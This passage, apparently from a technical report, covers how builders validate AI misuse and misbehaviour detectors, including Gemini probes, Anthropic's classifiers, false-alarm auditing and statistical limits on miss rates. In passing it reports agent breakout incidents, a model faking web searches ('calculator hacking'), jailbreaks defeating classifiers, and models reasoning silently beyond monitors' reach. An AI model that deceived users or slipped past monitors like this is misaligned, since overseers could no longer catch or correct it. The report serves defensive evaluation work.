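To guard against this, the builder can divide the failures into three sets, each with different attack types. The first is for fitting and the second is for tuning. The third is a test set, which the builder uses only once, after the detector, its settings and its threshold are final. If the builder changes something because the result is disappointing, the test set has become a tuning set, and the next version needs a new test set.

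Public test sets cannot stay held out, because developers train on them, as PIGuard's developers did. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that independent bodies hold test sets and control access to them. The people who write the attacks would then also be separate from those who build the detector, and less likely to share their blind spots.

### What a perfect score proves

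Suppose the detector catches all $n$ failures in the sealed set. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. With 60 failures the limit is 5%, and with 10 it is 26%. A single miss among the 60 raises it to 7.7%.

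The builder can also use this result to set the threshold of a finished detector. If the threshold is just below the lowest score of 60 failures, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is again 5%. This is the counterpart of setting the threshold at the highest benign score, but it does not limit false alarms. One unusually low-scoring failure could push the threshold so low that most benign cases raise an alarm.

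The formula requires independent failures, but red-team sets often contain many variants of a few ideas. If 60 attacks are ten variants of each of six templates, and the detector always catches or misses a whole template, there are only six independent results and the limit is 39%. For weaker dependence, Kaur gives the usual approximation that $n$ attacks count as about $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 60 attacks count as about 32, and the limit is 9%. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

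The limit also applies only to failures drawn from the same source as the sample. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution places no limit on another unless someone can justify a link between them. For example, catching sixty prompt injections doesn't show how often the detector would miss an agent that quietly drops a task.

Kaur's analysis of tests on models suggests how to weigh the evidence when a red team never gets a failure past the detector. Suppose the red team beats a bad detector in 90% of campaigns and a good one in 10%. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the detector is bad by 9. If the team instead beats good detectors in 85% of campaigns, an unsuccessful campaign divides those odds by only 1.5. The builder can estimate the success rate against bad detectors by having the same team attack a detector known to be weak.

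### Training on ten failures or fewer

Testing a detector on only ten confirmed failures can show little about how well it works, and those failures may be more useful in training. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark. They compared a balanced training set with one that used all the available negatives (1,750 non-spam emails or 340 honest answers).

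On average across the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, and recall at a 1% FPR by 0.093 and 0.034 respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. When the probes trained on emails had to detect spam in text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold made the average probe worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, and the probes seem to have learned the language model's style. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features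 kept improving even at twentyfold, so the best amount of expansion depends on the probe. A builder with no positives to set aside for testing could not measure that amount.

For the same reason, their main results use fixed hyperparameters. These still depended partly on labels, because the spam probes used the layer that had worked best in earlier research. When they tuned the regularisation strength, in an appendix, they used a separate pool of positives that a builder with ten failures would not have. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and they kept only the emails that the model itself classified correctly. The results show that ten examples can be enough for a simple and familiar distinction, far fewer than the roughly 3,100 labelled cases used to repair the sparse-feature detectors.

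### Learning from a queue of alarms

Most alarms from a deployed monitor are unlabelled. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from the agent monitors they tested were false. Their method ranks the alarms so that reviewers see the probable false ones first. For each monitor and dataset, its only labels are 40 runs that raised no alarm and that someone has verified as safe.

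Positive-unlabelled learning uses labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Here the "positive" class is the safe runs. The standard methods assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. The chance that a case $x$ has a label is then proportional to the chance that it is positive, so a classifier that separates labelled from unlabelled cases also ranks them correctly by their chance of being positive.

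A monitor breaks the assumption that verified safe runs are a random sample of all safe runs. If it flags every run that deletes a file, none of the verified safe runs will contain a deletion. A classifier trained on them would treat deletion as a sign of danger and wrongly flag the same safe runs. Yan and colleagues train a second classifier to tell flagged runs from unflagged ones, and shift the safe examples towards its boundary so that they look more like runs the monitor would flag. They also reduce the penalty for giving a high safety score to a flagged run that is probably a false alarm, and combine the rankings of three models. Their method still assumes that safe runs shifted to the boundary resemble the safe runs on the flagged side.

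The main test had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. Yan and colleagues kept the labels sealed until every ranking was final. Of the 27 alarms their method ranked as most probably false, an average of 22.7 were false, compared with 18 when a language model judged each run again and 12 when the monitors' own scores set the ranking. In a larger set of 4,054 alarms, only 16% were false. The top 5% of the ranking, about 200 alarms, included 94 false alarms, three times as many as a random order would give. But more than half of the alarms in that top 5% were genuine, so dismissing them without review would have discarded over a hundred real failures.

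A builder who reviews a detector's alarms can learn how many are false and what triggers them, which helps in deciding whether to raise the threshold. Missed failures raise no alarm, so someone has to review unflagged runs to find them. If 300 such runs contain no failures, the $3/n$ rule shows only that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs are failures, which is too loose a bound to help if the true rate is 10 in a million.

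### Incidents as validation data

A builder could test the detector on published incidents, which are failures that nobody staged, by reconstructing the transcripts of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue and counting how many raise an alarm. METR scores each case for overreach and for deception, so the builder could also check whether the detector does worse on the more deceptive ones. According to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent took steps in five of the cases that could have fooled a user who looked more closely, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Agents may not do this, but if one did it well, the case would not appear in the catalogue.

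This bias can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose half of all failures are clumsy and half are careful, and the detector catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the careful ones. Its true TPR is 55%. If people notice half of the clumsy failures but only one in twenty of the careful ones, ten of every eleven known incidents will be clumsy, and the detector's TPR on known incidents will be 84%. The bias is even worse if the detector found the incidents, because its TPR on them is then 100% by construction.

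Incidents discovered in other ways give a fairer test. The Next Web observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic found its cases by auditing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

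Companies also decide which incidents to publish. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It had regarded the newly exposed incident as similar to ones it had already shared. A catalogue built from such disclosures could therefore leave out repeated failures, which a detector builder would need to know which failures are common.

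OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected its own July 2026 incident as unsafe. But with only one incident tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 95%. Such a test is also more convincing if the threshold was final before the incident and the guardrails raise few alarms on harmless runs of similar work.

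### Whether red-team results predict later failures

No published study appears to have compared a detector's TPR on a red-team set with its TPR on real failures that came later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that benchmark results do not reliably predict how models behave in the real world.

The closest evidence is about how often models fail, not how often detectors catch those failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series to compare two ways of predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other simulated deployment by taking ordinary conversations with the previous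 model and having the new model write the next reply.

For disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. The simulation was worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

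A set of difficult prompts can still be good for testing a detector, since it supplies many failures. But it is a poor basis for estimating the base rate, which the builder needs to calculate what share of alarms will be real. Simulated deployment could provide both the base rate and a more natural validation set. It would also make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising staged scenarios. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell evaluations from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

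Finding rare failures by simulation requires a very large number of conversations. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI calculates that 100,000 sampled conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%, which follows from the $3/n$ rule. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to extrapolate from smaller samples. It finds that the risk from the most dangerous queries follows a power law in the number of queries, and uses this to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. A builder can use such a forecast to anticipate a failure, but it doesn't provide transcripts for testing a detector.

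Even the outcomes in Williams and colleagues' study depend on a detector. GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real conversations, with access to the model's reasoning. Any deception it missed would be absent from both the forecast and the results used to check it.

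## Reports from deployed systems

A company that runs a detector on real traffic can count the alarms and measure the cost, but it cannot count the failures the detector misses. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published papers on detectors for misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Misuse is easier to label than deception, because an expert can usually recognise a harmful request from its text. Both companies therefore had labelled failures to tune on, though many came from experts, paid testers or language models rather than real attackers.

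The papers describe the data and the rule used to set each threshold but do not give the thresholds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they omit some details to keep Anthropic's system secure. Google's paper also gives no alarm rate on live traffic. Other builders can copy these methods, but outsiders cannot check whether the deployed detectors meet their targets.

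### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it deployed such probes in its products. These prompts are hard to identify because they look much like requests from people who defend networks, and somewhat like ordinary coding questions.

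The training set had 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attacks and 41 were multi-turn attacks. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three splits, and some kinds of prompt appeared only in the test split.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
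| Long ordinary prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary prompts for training also came from a different Google product than those for validation and testing. None of the validation prompts were about coding, but all of the test prompts were. The test therefore measures whether a threshold chosen on one kind of traffic works on another. However, an appendix also lists long prompts and jailbreaks as validation examples, so the paper is inconsistent about what the validation set contained.

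Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on the validation data,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the false-positive rate on a benign dataset or the share of attacks missed on a harmful one. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The weights depend on the kind of error and not on how far a dataset differs from the training data. With only the two validation sets in the table, the average is $(50 \cdot \text{FPR} + 5 \cdot \text{miss rate})/55$. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms catches at least ten more points of attacks.

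Whether that is a sensible exchange depends on how common attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $C_m$ the cost of missing one, and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per request is

$$\pi\, C_m \cdot \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi)\, C_f \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Weights of 5 and 50 match this if $C_m/C_f = (1-\pi)/(10\pi)$. They then imply that a missed attack is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms if one request in 100,000 is an attack, but only about 100 if one in 1,000 is. The paper doesn't give a base rate, so readers can't tell which cost ratio the weights imply.

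The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. This produced few false alarms but too many missed attacks, so they raised the weight to 5. For the probe they eventually selected, the new weights raised the false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%. A builder without labelled attacks could have measured only the rise in false alarms.

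### Failure on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a short request with the code of several software projects. Training on these prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

The next table compares some of their detectors on the test data. The third column of figures applies the validation weights to the two short test sets alone. The paper doesn't report these values, but they follow from its error rates.

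| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error, short prompts | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token score | 1.05% | 13.69% | 2.20% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 1.18% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest token score | 0.3% | 15.31% | 1.66% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Highest token score, 20 heads | 1.12% | 9.51% | 1.88% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
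| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.42% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 0.3% | 8.58% | 1.05% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

Averaging token scores fails because a long prompt dilutes the harmful request. If the request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the other tokens score 0, the average over 900,000 tokens is about 0.001. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the code in the prompt still gets most of the total weight.

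Using the highest token score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The version that adds up the results of 20 separate scoring rules, called heads, flagged most of the long ordinary prompts. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window, so a single odd token matters less.

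### What the validation mix decided

On short prompts alone, the ordinary attention probe has a lower weighted error than the selected probe. A builder who validated only on short prompts would therefore have preferred the ordinary attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks. The same builder would have preferred the 20-head probe, which flags 82% of long ordinary prompts, to the averaging probe.

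Kramár and colleagues avoided this mistake by picking the architecture based on the test results, which covered long prompts. They used the validation set only to choose the threshold and the random seed. Selecting on test results may slightly overstate the chosen probe's performance, but the researchers don't claim that it is the best design, and the differences between their top designs were not statistically significant.

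The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. On average over ten designs, the chosen run's test loss was 0.008 lower than the median run's. Choosing with the test labels would have lowered it by 0.021, so using validation loss achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. For one design, the chosen run was slightly worse than the median. Some of the remaining gain depends on luck that no validation set could predict, but the researchers think a better mix of validation data might help them choose a run closer to the best one. Choosing the design mattered more than choosing the run, since the median run's test loss ranged from 0.025 for the best design to 0.064 for the averaging probe.

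An automated search provides more evidence that the mix matters. The researchers tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The score did include results on long prompts. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that use the highest token score, similar to those the researchers had developed by hand. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts.

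A builder with no labelled attacks could still have made long prompts from harmless requests. Testing on these prompts would have revealed the 20-head probe's false alarms, but it would have made the ordinary attention probe look perfect, because that probe flagged none of the prompts.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

The probe takes almost no compute to run, so Kramár and colleagues also used it to decide which prompts to send to a larger model. The system allows prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. It sends the rest to a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is instructed to judge whether the prompt is harmful.

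To choose the pair, the researchers sort labelled cases by probe score and start by sending every case to the larger model. They then let the probe decide cases at either end, allowing the lowest-scoring prompts or flagging the highest-scoring ones. At each step they extend whichever end adds the least weighted error per call saved. They can treat the two ends separately because allowing more low-scoring prompts doesn't affect the high-scoring ones. Error can fall, since the probe is sometimes right where the larger model is wrong.

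The combined system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The published curves come from trying thresholds on the test data, a form of oracle selection that the researchers consider harmless because they varied only one parameter.

The lower threshold is riskier than the upper one because attacks that score below it never reach the larger model. This matters most for attacks unlike the training data. The selected probe alone missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. If many of those attacks scored below the lower threshold, the combined system would miss them too.

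### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its classifiers largely on synthetic failures. Its staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it restricts acquiring controlled chemicals but permits explaining school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Automated tools then paraphrase or translate these and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. The training data also include harmless examples from contractors, but none from production traffic.

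Sharma and colleagues describe two versions of their classifiers with very different thresholds. They built the first to resist attack, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. No company could use the threshold tested, and a system that refused everything would also have passed.

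The second version had one classifier for requests and another for answers, each with its own threshold. The developers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on false alarms. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat prompts could not exceed 5%. The developers needed attacks as well as benign data to choose the best pair, because two classifiers can split the same total of false alarms in many ways.

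On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, this version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That is a net increase of about 19 refusals, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 95% may be somewhat optimistic, because those techniques could still have influenced the choice of thresholds. A similar system with a different constitution refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

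### A threshold set on public chats and tested on production traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison between the benign data used to calibrate a detector and the traffic it later faced. A rebuilt version of the earlier design, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% of production traffic. A newer classifier that reads each answer together with the request was calibrated in the same way and refused 0.038% of production traffic.

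They also built a two-stage system, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better classifier. They set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and the second so that the better classifier alone would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The refusal rate in production was 0.036%, lower partly because both stages must flag a conversation before the system refuses it.

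WildChat therefore overestimated refusals by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, whereas in the laboratory study of jailbreak detectors, thresholds set on curated prompts raised far too many alarms on real ones. Overestimating refusals is better for users than underestimating them, but it also means that Anthropic could have lowered the thresholds and still refused no more than 0.1% of production traffic. Lower thresholds would have caught more attacks, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

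In the final system, a linear probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In the paper's preliminary tests, the researchers tuned such weights on the same attacks they used for evaluation, but equal weights did almost as well, much as they had in Naagarajan and Streif's monitor. The probe did best when it read every layer, so there was no need to choose one.

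Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on production traffic for a month in shadow mode, where it scores conversations without affecting them. It would have refused 0.05% of traffic, which they compare with 0.38% for the 2025 system. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% probably comes from different thresholds, training data or traffic. The reduction in computation is clearer. The new system uses about 40 times less than the single classifier that reads requests and answers together.

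The red-team results favour the final system less decisively than they appear to. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same tester are also not independent, and the two systems protected different models.

Whether testing finds a jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found general methods of defeating the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal in October 2026 of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. A threshold that held against the bounty programme may need to change when a stronger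 attacker tests it.

### Over-refusal sets as benign data

A refusal threshold is the score above which a system declines to answer, so each false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer. Over-refusal sets contain harmless prompts that a crude detector would probably refuse. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench has about 80,000, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones.

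These sets are deliberately unlike ordinary traffic, so their refusal rates are a poor estimate of how often a deployed system will refuse. Sharma and colleagues allowed refusals to increase ten times as much on OR-Bench as on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Suppose 1% of real requests resemble OR-Bench, and a detector refuses 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then refuses 0.149% of all requests, and a third of its refusals fall on that 1%. A builder who set the threshold for a 0.1% refusal rate on OR-Bench would probably lose many detections to protect a small share of users.

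Small sets also can't measure refusal rates as low as those in production. If a detector refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the 95% upper limit on its refusal rate for such prompts is still 1.2%, 24 times the rate of Anthropic's final system on live traffic.

Refusal rates by topic are mainly useful for comparing detectors that refuse equally often overall. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions. The probe Google selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short harmless security questions. A builder who looked only at average traffic would not notice that the mistaken refusals fall mostly on chemists and security staff.

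### Thresholds that follow reviewers' time

When every alarm goes to a person, the threshold may depend on how many cases reviewers can read. If they can read $B$ of the $N$ cases that arrive each day, the builder sets the threshold so that a fraction $B/N$ of recent traffic scores above it. This calculation needs no labels, even for benign cases.

We return to the service with 1,000,000 requests and 10 lies a day. We assume that a reviewer spends six hours a day on alarms and five minutes on each, and so reads 72 a day. We also assume, as for the good layer in the theoretical example, that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for benign scores and 3 for lies.

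| Reviewers | Cases read per day | Share of traffic | Threshold | Lies caught per day, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 0.072% | 3.19 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1,440 | 0.144% | 2.98 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 2,880 | 0.288% | 2.76 | 5.9 |

Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 would catch less than one more lie a day. A second automated stage could help more. At a threshold of 2.33, the probe would flag about 10,000 honest requests and 7.5 lies a day. If a larger model then cleared 90% of the honest requests and kept 90% of the lies, reviewers would receive about 1,000 cases containing 6.75 lies, which 20 people could read with time to spare. The company could calculate the reviewers' workload from its traffic, but it would need labelled lies to know how many lies the system catches.

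A threshold tied to capacity also hides changes in the traffic. If an automated campaign sends 5,000 high-scoring requests in a day, the threshold rises and the reviewers still receive 1,440 cases, now nearly all from the campaign. Because the number of alarms is fixed, the company has to watch the scores themselves.

Anthropic has a monitor that helps to order the queue of conversations for human review. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction to assess the conversation after each of Claude's responses. The output records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and includes a priority score for review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

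On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another detector, not the share of all misuse caught. If the stronger classifier finds half of all real misuse and all its flags are correct, self-assessment catches at least 39% of real misuse, and at most 89% if it also finds everything the classifier missed. If the classifier also supplied the benign labels, misuse that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false alarm. Ordering by priority matters because a 1% false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than people could review.

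### Monitors for a model's own misbehaviour

Anthropic is more cautious about monitors that read a model's activations to check for misbehaviour by the model itself. In December 2026 its interpretability team said that these monitors, some of which already run in production, are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors build on tools that translate the model's internal activity into text.

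The company wants them because reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This caution is compatible with Anthropic's use of a linear probe to screen for misuse. A fine-tuned classifier backs up that probe, and the company could test the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work it had kept out of training, whereas there is no comparable record for testing a monitor for spontaneous deception.

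### Failures that raise no alarm

The refusal rate on live traffic puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, even without labels. If a detector flags a share $r$ of all requests, and a share $\pi$ of all requests are failures, its false-positive rate can't exceed $r/(1-\pi)$. Anthropic's 0.05% is therefore close to an upper limit on the system's false-positive rate for that month, whether or not some of the refused requests were real attacks. The true-positive rate can't be estimated from the refusal rate alone.

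A second detector can find some of the failures that the first one misses. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. If two detectors make independent errors, their overlap can also be used to estimate the total number of failures. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 failures among one detector's alarms and 80 among another's, with 60 in common. The first detector caught 60 of the second's 80, so its true-positive rate is about 75% and there are about 133 failures in all. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same failures, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither detector can catch.

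Companies could also let outsiders test their monitors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check specific claims, including that its monitors cover every internal use of its models and would detect a rogue deployment. A first pilot with OpenAI towards such an evaluation has been announced. An evaluator could measure coverage from the company's records, but would probably have to stage a rogue deployment to test detection.
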